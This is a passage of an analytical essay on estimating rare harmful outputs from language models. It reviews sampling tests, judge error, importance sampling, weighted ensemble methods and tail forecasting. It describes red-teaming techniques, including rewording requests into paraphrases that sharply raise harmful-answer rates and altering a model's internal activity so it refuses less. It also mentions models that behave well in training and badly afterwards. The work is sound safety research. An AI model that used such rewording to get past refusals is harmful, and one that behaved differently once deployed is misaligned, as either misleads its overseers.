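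The table also doesn't show that the greedy test understated the average risk. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The share of all answers that were harmful could be as low as 0.0074%, if each of those requests produced only one, or as high as 74%, if every answer to them was harmful. The greedy figure of 1.6% lies within that range. The two tests also differ in both decoding method and number of attempts. To separate the two effects, we would need the average share of harmful answers at temperature 1, which we could calculate from the same samples.

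With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but Angell and colleagues report that the order reverses after about 1,000 samples per request. In a smaller test in the same paper, on 100 of the requests, 11% had produced a harmful answer from Llama and 17% from Qwen after 100 samples. The order seems to reverse because Qwen has more requests with a substantial risk of a harmful answer, while Llama has more with a small risk.

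Which of two models is safer can depend on the measure. Suppose one model gives harmful answers half the time on 10 of 100 requests and never on the rest, while another gives them 0.1% of the time on all 100. After 10,000 samples per request, the first model will have given at least one harmful answer to 10% of requests and the second to practically all of them, so the second ranks worse in a table like the one above. But if every request arrived equally often, only 0.1% of the second model's answers would be harmful, compared with 5% of the first's.

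The count of requests with at least one harmful answer is more useful for judging what a persistent user could get. Someone who resent each request 100 times would succeed with about 11% of the requests in the Llama test, and could do better by rewording them. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request without trying to make them more effective. They estimated the risk of each paraphrase with importance sampling, which needs far fewer samples for rare events, and then sampled the riskiest one directly. With 100 samples per request, using the riskiest paraphrase instead of the original wording raised the share of requests with a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

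These are the worst of 25 wordings, so they overstate the effect of an average rewording. Still, for one question to Llama about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk rose from about one in 8 million in the original wording to 28% in the worst paraphrase. A tester who sampled the original ten thousand times would almost certainly have found nothing, and might reasonably have concluded that the model handled the subject safely.

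### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read 3 million answers, so a repeated-sampling test depends on an automatic judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, which would be excellent for most purposes. If the test samples 10,000 answers to a request and all of them are harmless, there is still a 63% chance that the judge flags at least one. In a test with one answer per request, the same judge would wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless answers.

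More generally, let p be the true per-query risk, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate at which it flags answers is

sp + f(1 − p).

If p is much smaller than f, this rate is close to f, whatever the exact value of p. With p at one in 100,000, f at one in 10,000 and s at 90%, more than nine in ten flags are false. A judge's false-alarm rate therefore sets a practical limit on how small a risk it can measure by itself, however many samples the tester takes.

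Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are fallible but don't report a false-alarm rate for theirs. Their judge gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. Its instructions describe a five-point scale whose three middle grades are for partial help, which may be "incomplete, vague, incorrect, or insufficiently actionable". A score of 0.75 appears to correspond to the highest of these. One of the paper's examples of a 0.75 answer offers general information about how people produce fake identity documents, warns that doing so is illegal, and then starts a list of steps. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a safety failure, partly depending on how specific the steps are. The paper's comparison of importance sampling with direct sampling doesn't help estimate the false-alarm rate, because both use the same judge.

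If the judge had the same false-alarm rate for every model and every request, that rate couldn't be much above one in 50,000, or the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. False alarms at that rate would account for only about 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, far short of the 74% flagged. But the rate probably varies between models. A model that tends to warn the user and then discuss the subject in general terms produces many more borderline answers than one that refuses in a sentence, so some of the gap between Llama and Olmo could come from how they refuse.

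Having people check one flagged answer for each affected request would have taken fairly little work, since that comes to fewer than 900 answers across all five models. If most of them were plainly harmful, the main finding would hold. I suspect it does for the weaker models, where the percentages are very high, but the figures for Phi-4 and Olmo are less certain.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

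Broadwater samples each prompt fewer times but covers a wider range of prompts. His method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, borrows from the engineering practice of running components under heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner. It stresses the model by sampling repeatedly at several temperature settings.

The first phase was a calibration on one model, Gemma 3N E4B, which failed on about 5.5% of outputs at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The second phase compared GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by taking three outputs per prompt at temperature zero and scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. He then took 100 outputs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20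 at 0.8.

He gives exact failure rates for two of the models, at temperature zero:

| Measure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style score, 3 outputs per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful outputs, 100 per prompt | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful, no explicit refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Broadwater concludes that two models with nearly identical benchmark scores can differ greatly in how often they fail. The table does show a large difference, but repeated sampling can't have uncovered it, because the expected average score is the same whether a tester takes three outputs per prompt or 100. Broadwater's scoring rules give 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a missing refusal and 0 for anything else. Under these rules, the results from 100 outputs per prompt give Gemma a score of 0.876 and GPT-OSS a score of 0.924, well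 below their scores of 0.978 and 0.989 on the shallow test. Both tests used the same prompts and temperature. The gaps are about six and four standard errors even if we assume the noisiest possible sampling, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Something else must have differed, perhaps the way the judge applied the scoring rules.

The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Gibberish accounts for 6.1 of the 7.8 percentage points in GPT-OSS's failure rate. It is a nuisance and in some settings a hazard, but not what most people mean by a harmful answer. For Gemma, 14.1 of the 19.5 points are answers that contained no explicit refusal. The judge's instructions require a refusal whenever the prompt has harmful intent, so an answer that steers the user towards something safe without explicitly refusing still counts as a failure. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS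 under the widest definition, 11 times as often under the intermediate one and 4.2 times as often under the narrowest.

To check for judge error, Broadwater reviewed 100 outputs by hand to see whether the labels matched the rules. He doesn't report an error rate from this review, and even a perfect result would rule out only error rates above about 3%. An error rate below that could still matter, more so for a measured failure rate of 1.3% than for one of 19.5%. He recommends also checking answers near the line between a safe response and a missing refusal, where the judge's decisions affect the totals most.

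In the study, testing at temperature zero did not make the models look systematically safer on average. The failure rate changed little between temperature zero and 0.8 for three of the four models, and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature zero were gibberish, so the drop may have occurred because always choosing the most likely token can trap a model in repetition, and a little randomness would break the loop.

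Broadwater also found that the estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 outputs per prompt. This is enough for averages of several per cent over 90 prompts, but not for the rare failures that Angell and colleagues were looking for. Taking more samples need not be expensive for models of this size. At his prices, 50 outputs for each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, including the judge, so 10,000 outputs per prompt would cost about $190.

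### The "deterministic illusion"

The preprint *Stochastic CHAOS* makes the strongest claim against greedy testing. It argues that greedy safety checks "systematically underestimate risk" and that the error grows as models become more capable. It compares the share of attack prompts that get a harmful greedy answer with the share that get at least one harmful answer in eight samples. The share rises from 60% with greedy answers to 75% with eight samples for Phi-2, an older and weaker model, from 6% to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3% to 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

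It is not clear whether these numbers were measured or simulated. The table's caption introduces its main finding with "In our simulations", and the caption to a similar table on reasoning refers to "simulated values". The section on safety omits the number of prompts and the accuracy of the judge. It does describe a full experimental procedure, so the numbers may come from real models, but they are weak evidence about the models named until someone reproduces them.

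Even if these figures are accurate, they don't support the whole claim, because the rise from 6% to 32% may simply reflect eight chances to produce a harmful answer instead of one. If 32% of prompts produced at least one harmful answer in eight, the share of harmful answers could be as low as 4%, which is below the greedy figure of 6%.

The claim about capable models rests on an "illusion index", the share of the eight-sample risk that the greedy test misses. The index is 0.20 for Phi-2 and 0.89 for the DeepSeek model. But among the five models with the lowest greedy rates, the gap between the two tests is always 25 to 27 percentage points, so the index rises mainly because the greedy rate falls. The DeepSeek model has the highest index but the lowest eight-sample risk of the seven, although the preprint says that stronger models hide "the fattest harmful tails". Both tests rank the seven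 models in the same order.

The narrower point, that a greedy test can miss harmful answers that sampling would produce, is sound and needs no experiment. We need real measurements of per-query risk to know how often this matters in practice, and Angell and colleagues provide much better ones.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

All of these experiments use models that are small or old by 2026 standards. The five that Angell and colleagues sampled have between about 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the tests covered single answers without extended reasoning. The experiments also tested models without the instructions and filters that a commercial service may add, which can change the risk considerably. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives additional safety instructions, so even a developer's own figure can depend on which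 version of the system the developer tests.

The prompts are a more basic problem, because nearly all of them ask for something harmful. Suppose one in 10,000 queries in a real deployment resembles the requests in Anthropic's Opus 4.1 test, and the model mishandles 1.24% of those. A million queries would then include 100 such requests and produce about 1.2 bad answers. If the true proportion were one in 1,000, there would be about 12 bad answers, so a tenfold error in the proportion of such requests would distort the forecast as much as a tenfold error in the model's failure rate.

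If each of the other 999,900 queries had only a one-in-100,000 risk of a harmful answer, together they would produce about ten failures, roughly eight times as many as the harmful requests would. A test set of harmful requests would miss all ten, however many times the tester sampled each request. Angell and colleagues looked at two failures that can follow innocent questions, flattering the user and making things up. But because a typical innocent question had a negligible chance of producing either, they used 20 leading questions for each failure, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. They call a realistic sample of ordinary prompts an extremely valuable next step.

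## How can a failure too rare to appear in testing be measured?

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of m independent trials. As before, the chance that all m pass is about e^(−mp) when p is small. To find an upper bound, we look for the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

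e^(−mp) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives mp = 2.996, so after m trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/m. This is called the rule of three.

A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. To hold aggregate risk to 1% over a billion queries, an operator needs a per-query risk of about one in 100 billion, and supporting that figure this way would take 300 billion clean trials.

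The 95% refers to the procedure. If the true rate is 3/m or higher, at most 5% of such tests come out clean. That isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/m, which depends on what the developer believed beforehand. (Someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely would reach almost the same number.)

The rule can reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10 million trials is ten times safer than a one-in-a-million claim requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/m, so the developer would have needed about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

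When a test does produce failures, the failure rate is usually bounded with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.1% and an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote, where a misprint puts the upper end below the lower one. With no failures, the upper end is 3.7/m, slightly above the rule of three's 3/m, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side and the rule of three allows 5%.

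All these bounds assume independent trials. If an agent makes one random draw per run of 100 queries, 3 million clean queries amount to 30,000 trials, and the bound is one in 10,000. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful outputs, the bound rises to 3.3/m.

Three million outputs would cost about $250 at Broadwater's prices for small models. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would produce about 300 false alarms, few enough for a person to read. Direct sampling can therefore support quite strong claims about the average risk of a cheap model. Getting the same assurance for each query separately is much more expensive. It would cost about $79,000 for the 313 harmful requests in the 10,000-sample experiment, and far more for a large model or for agents whose runs last hours.

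Measuring a small risk also takes many more samples than bounding it. The relative standard error of a direct estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one sample in a million fails, observing that many takes about 100 million samples.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. The tester then corrects for the substitution:

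1. Draw k outputs from the proposal.
2. Judge whether each output is harmful.
3. Give each harmful output a weight, equal to its probability under the target (the model under test) divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

An output that is a hundred times as likely under the proposal as under the target appears a hundred times too often, and its weight of 0.01 cancels the excess. The estimate is therefore correct on average.

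Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability 0.0001, and a tester can take 500 samples. If she draws them directly from the model, she sees no harmful answers 95% of the time. Otherwise she nearly always sees exactly one and estimates the risk at 1/500, which is twenty times too high.

Now suppose she has a proposal that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and that every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target, so each has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples, she should expect 50 harmful answers and an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. The number of harmful answers has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 6.7, so the relative error is 6.7/50, about 13%. Direct sampling would need more than half a million samples to reach the same relative error.

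This example is unusually favourable because all the weights are the same. Suppose instead that the target gives two kinds of harmful answer, a set of instructions and a story containing the same information, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal produces the instructions almost 10% of the time but the story only once in 10,000 answers.

In 95% of tests no story appears, and the estimate is close to 0.00005, half the true risk. The weights in these tests are all similar, so the tester would calculate a small margin of error and have no sign that anything was missing. In the other 5% a story appears with a weight of 0.5, which raises the estimate to about 0.001, ten times the true risk. The estimates still average out to the true risk of 0.0001 over many tests, but few, if any, come close to it.

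If the proposal never produced the story, the estimate would miss half the risk, however many samples the tester took. For this estimate, the proposal must therefore give a nonzero probability to every harmful output the target could produce. Angell and colleagues go further and require this for all the target's possible outputs. However, as the story shows, a nonzero probability isn't much use if it is tiny.

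### A proposal made from the target

Angell and colleagues create their proposal model by altering the target's internal activity as it generates text, so that it refuses less often. This requires no retraining, and the altered copy is more likely than an unrelated unsafe model to fail in the ways the target does.

Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target. At each token, the program can mix the altered model's probabilities with the original ones, and after a chosen number of tokens it can switch to the original model. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under the proposal and the target, so they don't affect the weight. Mixing guarantees coverage and limits the weights. If the mixture is half original and the switch comes after ten tokens, every answer is at least 1/1,024 as likely under the proposal as under the target, so no weight can exceed 1,024. That limit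 doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because a weight of 0.5 was enough to ruin the estimate in the example above.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the risk itself, and one sample would be enough. Building this proposal would require already knowing the risk, so the researchers search for the closest match by varying three settings: the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point. They generate answers under randomly chosen settings and weight the harmful ones according to how likely they are under the target. They then choose the combination of settings that makes those weighted answers most probable. They run this search on 10% of the requests and apply the result to all of them.

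A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes them less like the target's, so the weights vary more. When the researchers compared alterations of different strengths at 500 samples per request, the selected proposal had the lowest error for every model they tried.

The estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimate that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and report that 500 can be enough for a risk of around one in 10,000. For flattery and fabrication, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two. These savings don't account for the computation needed to search for a proposal and to calculate each answer's probability under two models.

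The check against direct sampling is informative only for risks of about one in 10,000 or higher, because the researchers excluded every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of producing a harmful answer in that many samples, and if it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

Yet the paper gives much smaller figures. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated risk is 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen's estimate for a paraphrase of the same request is 14%. We should treat estimates this small as showing that the proposal found little or nothing, and the same applies to the one-in-8-million figure for Llama in the previous section. When the estimate is zero, the rule of three only bounds the proposal's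 failure rate, at 0.3% for a thousand clean samples. To bound the target's rate, the tester has to multiply that by the largest weight a harmful answer could have, which may be more than 1.

The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models, though their developers could. Angell and colleagues suggest extending it from single answers to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from each turn, but the product can vary widely. If the weights were independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, their product over ten turns would have a standard deviation of about 32. The standard deviation would be far larger over the hundreds of turns that an agent's run may have.

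### Weighted Ensemble sampling

A newer method needs no proposal because it draws every token from the target. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it from a 1996 technique for simulating how proteins bind. The program generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and gives more of the remaining computation to those that seem to be heading towards harm.

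Suppose the program starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look like refusals and two look like compliance. The program gives each group 50 of the 100 places. It keeps 50 refusals, which share a weight of 0.98, and makes 50 copies of the compliant openings, which share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It then continues every answer with fresh random draws. If five of the compliant copies end in harm and no other answer does, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. An estimate from 100 ordinary samples could only have been a whole percentage, such as 0% or 1%.

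The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, because copying and discarding leave each group's total weight unchanged. But the grouping strongly affects how much the estimate varies. In the example, all 50 copies come from two openings, and a test that happened to begin with none or four such openings would give a very different result. Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal activity, then switch to the harm score of the unfinished answer once there is enough text to judge.

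They compared the method with the estimator of Angell and colleagues by measuring how often one opening led a small story-writing model to produce a toxic story. They gave each method 14,336 samples per test. The table gives estimates per 100,000 stories. The direct-sampling row and the efficiency of importance sampling are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between tests | Tests that gave zero | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
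|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best version shown | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.2 |

Efficiency here is the ratio of variances, which is also the ratio of sample sizes needed for equal accuracy. The best version of Weighted Ensemble is about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while importance sampling is less efficient. Weighted Ensemble and importance sampling almost always find a failure, whereas direct sampling usually finds none. But the standard deviation is larger than the average in every row, so a single test of this size is unreliable.

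Liu and colleagues emphasise that the averages from the best versions of their method are within 1% to 4% of a reference value of 1.24, while the average from importance sampling is off by 35%. But the reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories in roughly a million samples, so its standard error is 28%. The two methods' averages are also too uncertain to tell apart.

Importance sampling did much worse here than in the original paper, which is still surprising. One possible reason is that the story model isn't trained to refuse, so there may be no simple way to make it fail more often while otherwise behaving the same. Another is that importance sampling depends heavily on a careful choice of proposal distribution, and the people running the test were also introducing a rival method.

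The same researchers tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per test and five repetitions. Their best version was closer to the reference than importance sampling in all three categories. However, the failures were not especially rare, with risks of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, direct sampling would have been about as consistent as Weighted Ensemble at 2.6% and more consistent at 3.8%. At 0.25%, Weighted Ensemble had less than half the spread of direct sampling, although five repetitions are weak evidence.

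The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another story test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Rescoring the existing samples gave 28.5 with one version of Weighted Ensemble and 12.1 with importance sampling, whose proposal the researchers had chosen for the original definition. The paper proves that an ideal proposal for the old definition would give zero probability to outputs that only the new definition counts as harmful. A proposal that mixes in the target distribution gives those outputs some probability, but may produce them too rarely to help. A developer still revising its definition of harm would have good reason to prefer samples drawn from the target distribution.

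### Random outputs and random inputs

Both of these methods hold the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random draws lead to harm. Other research makes the query random and the model deterministic, which gives a different probability.

Two chatbots can each mishandle one query in 1,000 on average but fail in different ways. The first always fails on 0.1% of queries and never on the rest. The second has a 0.1% chance of failing on each query, but its greedy answers are all safe. Sampling outputs for a fixed query gives a failure rate of 0% or 100% for the first chatbot and 0.1% for the second. Sampling queries and taking the greedy answer to each gives 0.1% for the first and zero for the second. The average risk in a deployment depends on the randomness of both the queries and the outputs.

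Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability that a model does something on a random input when the behaviour is too rare for random testing to find. They called the general problem "low probability estimation". They were partly motivated by the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly afterwards. In principle, a sufficiently broad distribution of inputs would include some that trigger the bad behaviour, and an estimator might detect it without anyone finding those inputs.

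Their experiments were much simpler. They used models with one, two and four layers, and the rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest score. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They calculated reference probabilities from 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and allowed each method roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536).

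Two of the four methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that favour the chosen token. One changes the probability of each input token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, so they don't need to find a triggering input. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

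Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimated one, so a perfect estimate scores zero. For the four-layer model, the average score was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for the other search method, 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess, which is roughly what direct sampling could achieve. A score of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, and 2.62 to one 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. The search methods improve on the constant guess, but not enough to give a precise figure.

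Even these scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to known probabilities. They left out the token being scored when they fitted the curve, but a real user wouldn't know the other tokens' probabilities either.

Importance sampling over inputs also can't work when the search fails to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can estimate its probability by treating the output as random. This is a good reason to keep working on extrapolation, although they found that QLD's assumption of independence limited its accuracy even with many more samples.

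### Too high or too low

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs but a scoring formula that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The formula also has a setting for how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Without the adjustment, it became clear that the search methods were weak on the rarest tokens, for which they often found no triggering input and returned zero.

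Parulekar and Liu also proposed an estimator based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The estimator starts with a population of internal activations, discards those furthest from producing the chosen token, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. It repeats this process until some of them produce the token, then multiplies the proportions kept at each step to estimate the token's probability.

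When underestimates and overestimates by the same ratio were penalised about equally, the new estimator beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The researchers suggest that overestimation may suit an audit for catastrophic risks. That seems right if these two methods are the only choices, but QLD's bias is largest for the rarest events, and a developer can't tell how large it is without knowing the true probability. An accurate estimate with an explicit margin added would be better.

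The new estimator has a similar difficulty because it relies on a fitted curve for how often extreme activations occur, and this curve matters most where there are the fewest data. In the tuning experiments, replacing a heavy-tailed curve with a normal one typically raised the error score about fivefold. The program may also reach activations that no real text could produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification that a model is safe.

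Even the reference values are uncertain at this level. A token with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the relative error is about 48%. That is small compared with the errors of the estimators, but direct checking soon becomes impractical for risks this rare. At the prices above, 4.3 billion answers from a small chatbot would cost about $360,000, and the estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk would still have a relative error of about half.

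## Can the risk of a large deployment be forecast from a small test?

A test gives no direct evidence about queries outside it, even if the tester can measure the risk of each query in it exactly. If one query in 100,000 is unusually risky, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. Jones and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, proposed a way to use the tested queries to forecast the risk of the untested ones. A test with no harmful answers can still show that some queries had a risk of one in a million and others one in 10,000. A forecaster can use the spread of these risks to estimate how much higher the largest risk would be in a larger sample.

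### From a list of risks to a straight line

Suppose a tester draws m queries at random from the source that will supply the deployment, and measures the risk p of each. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one query in n reaches. With m = 1,000, the tester can get a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but has to extrapolate to estimate Q(100,000).

Extending a trend in p, or in the logarithm of p, can give an answer above 100%. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each risk to a score,

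ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22 and 50% has 0.37. The score can take any value, and every value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Keep the ten queries with the highest scores.
2. For each of them, estimate the share of all possible queries that score at least as high. For the i-th highest of m, this is about i/(m + 1).
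3. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares, so that log(share) = aψ + b.
4. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast of Q(n).

Solving the line gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which contradicts its own previous line.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name.

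They expect this family by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. They treat drawing more queries as a similar kind of search. The analogy is suggestive, but the theory doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range that matters. For example, the maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also tends towards a Gumbel, yet the normal distribution's tail is curved. Whether the line is straight enough therefore has to be tested empirically.

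### One line, three forecasts

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have a risk of at least 0.000001, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a risk of at least 0.0001. The score rises by 0.405 between these two points, so the line rises by another 0.405 for every further tenfold increase in n. Each of these rises shrinks −log p by a third. With base-10 logarithms, −log p goes from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78.

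| One query in | Risk of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 45% | Forecast |

A straight line through the logarithms of the risks would have given 1% at one in 10,000 and 100% at one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Their forecast of worst-query risk, the largest p among the n queries, is Q(n). In the example, this is 1.7% for a deployment of 100,000 queries.

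Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds some threshold τ, so it excludes queries that produce the behaviour only by a rare accident of sampling. The forecast frequency is one in n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals τ. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has a risk above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion above 50%.

To forecast aggregate risk, the forecaster draws n risks at random, most from the test results and the top 1/m from the fitted line. She then calculates the chance of at least one harmful output as before, with one answer per query.

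Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is risky, as the experiments showed. In the worked example, a deployment of a million queries has a forecast worst-query risk of 6.5%. But the riskiest 1% of queries, averaged over the fitted line, add about 1.3 in a million to the mean risk of all queries. Even if the other 99% were safe, a million queries would have a 73% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A search for a prompt that reliably breaks the model would find none, so it would miss this risk.

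About 92% of the risk in that top 1% comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. A test of 1,000 queries would therefore usually put the average risk far too low, even if the tester measured each query's risk perfectly.

### Forecasting dangerous information

The main experiments covered questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each question, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast worst-query risk, the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

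To keep the computation manageable, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which can be calculated without generating any answers. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets. It also includes a second set of experiments, on misaligned choices.

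| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 (47 times) | 2.4 (235 times) |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 (19 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1 times) | 0.12 (1.3 times) |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 (11 times) | 4.1 (12,500 times) |

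The Gumbel-tail method clearly does better, but an average error of a factor of 47 is large for a forecast that might be used to decide whether to release a model. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. When forecasting 90,000 queries from 900, the example highlighted in the paper's introduction, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

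The improvement depends largely on the size of the test. With 100 test queries and 10,000 in deployment, the average error was 2.15 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.10 for the baseline. With 1,000 test queries, the errors were 1.29 and 2.03 respectively. In a test of 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top 10%, which may not yet follow the trend of the extreme tail.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Even the exact value of Q(n) would fall below the actual worst query 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries lands in the top 1/n. That makes 63% a better benchmark for a forecast of Q(n) than the 50% the researchers say to expect from an unbiased method, so the method errs towards caution more than the 34% suggests.

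The probability of a fixed sentence is also a poor measure of the risk of a harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each answer contained a key term. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in deployments of up to 10,000. Their average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an average error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3.

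These errors are much smaller than those for fixed sentences, partly because the risks were higher. A forecast can't exceed 100%, so when the true risk is 60%, it can be too high by a factor of at most 1.7. More usefully, when the highest risk was below 50% in the test and above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the method gave false alarms, predicting such a rise when none occurred.

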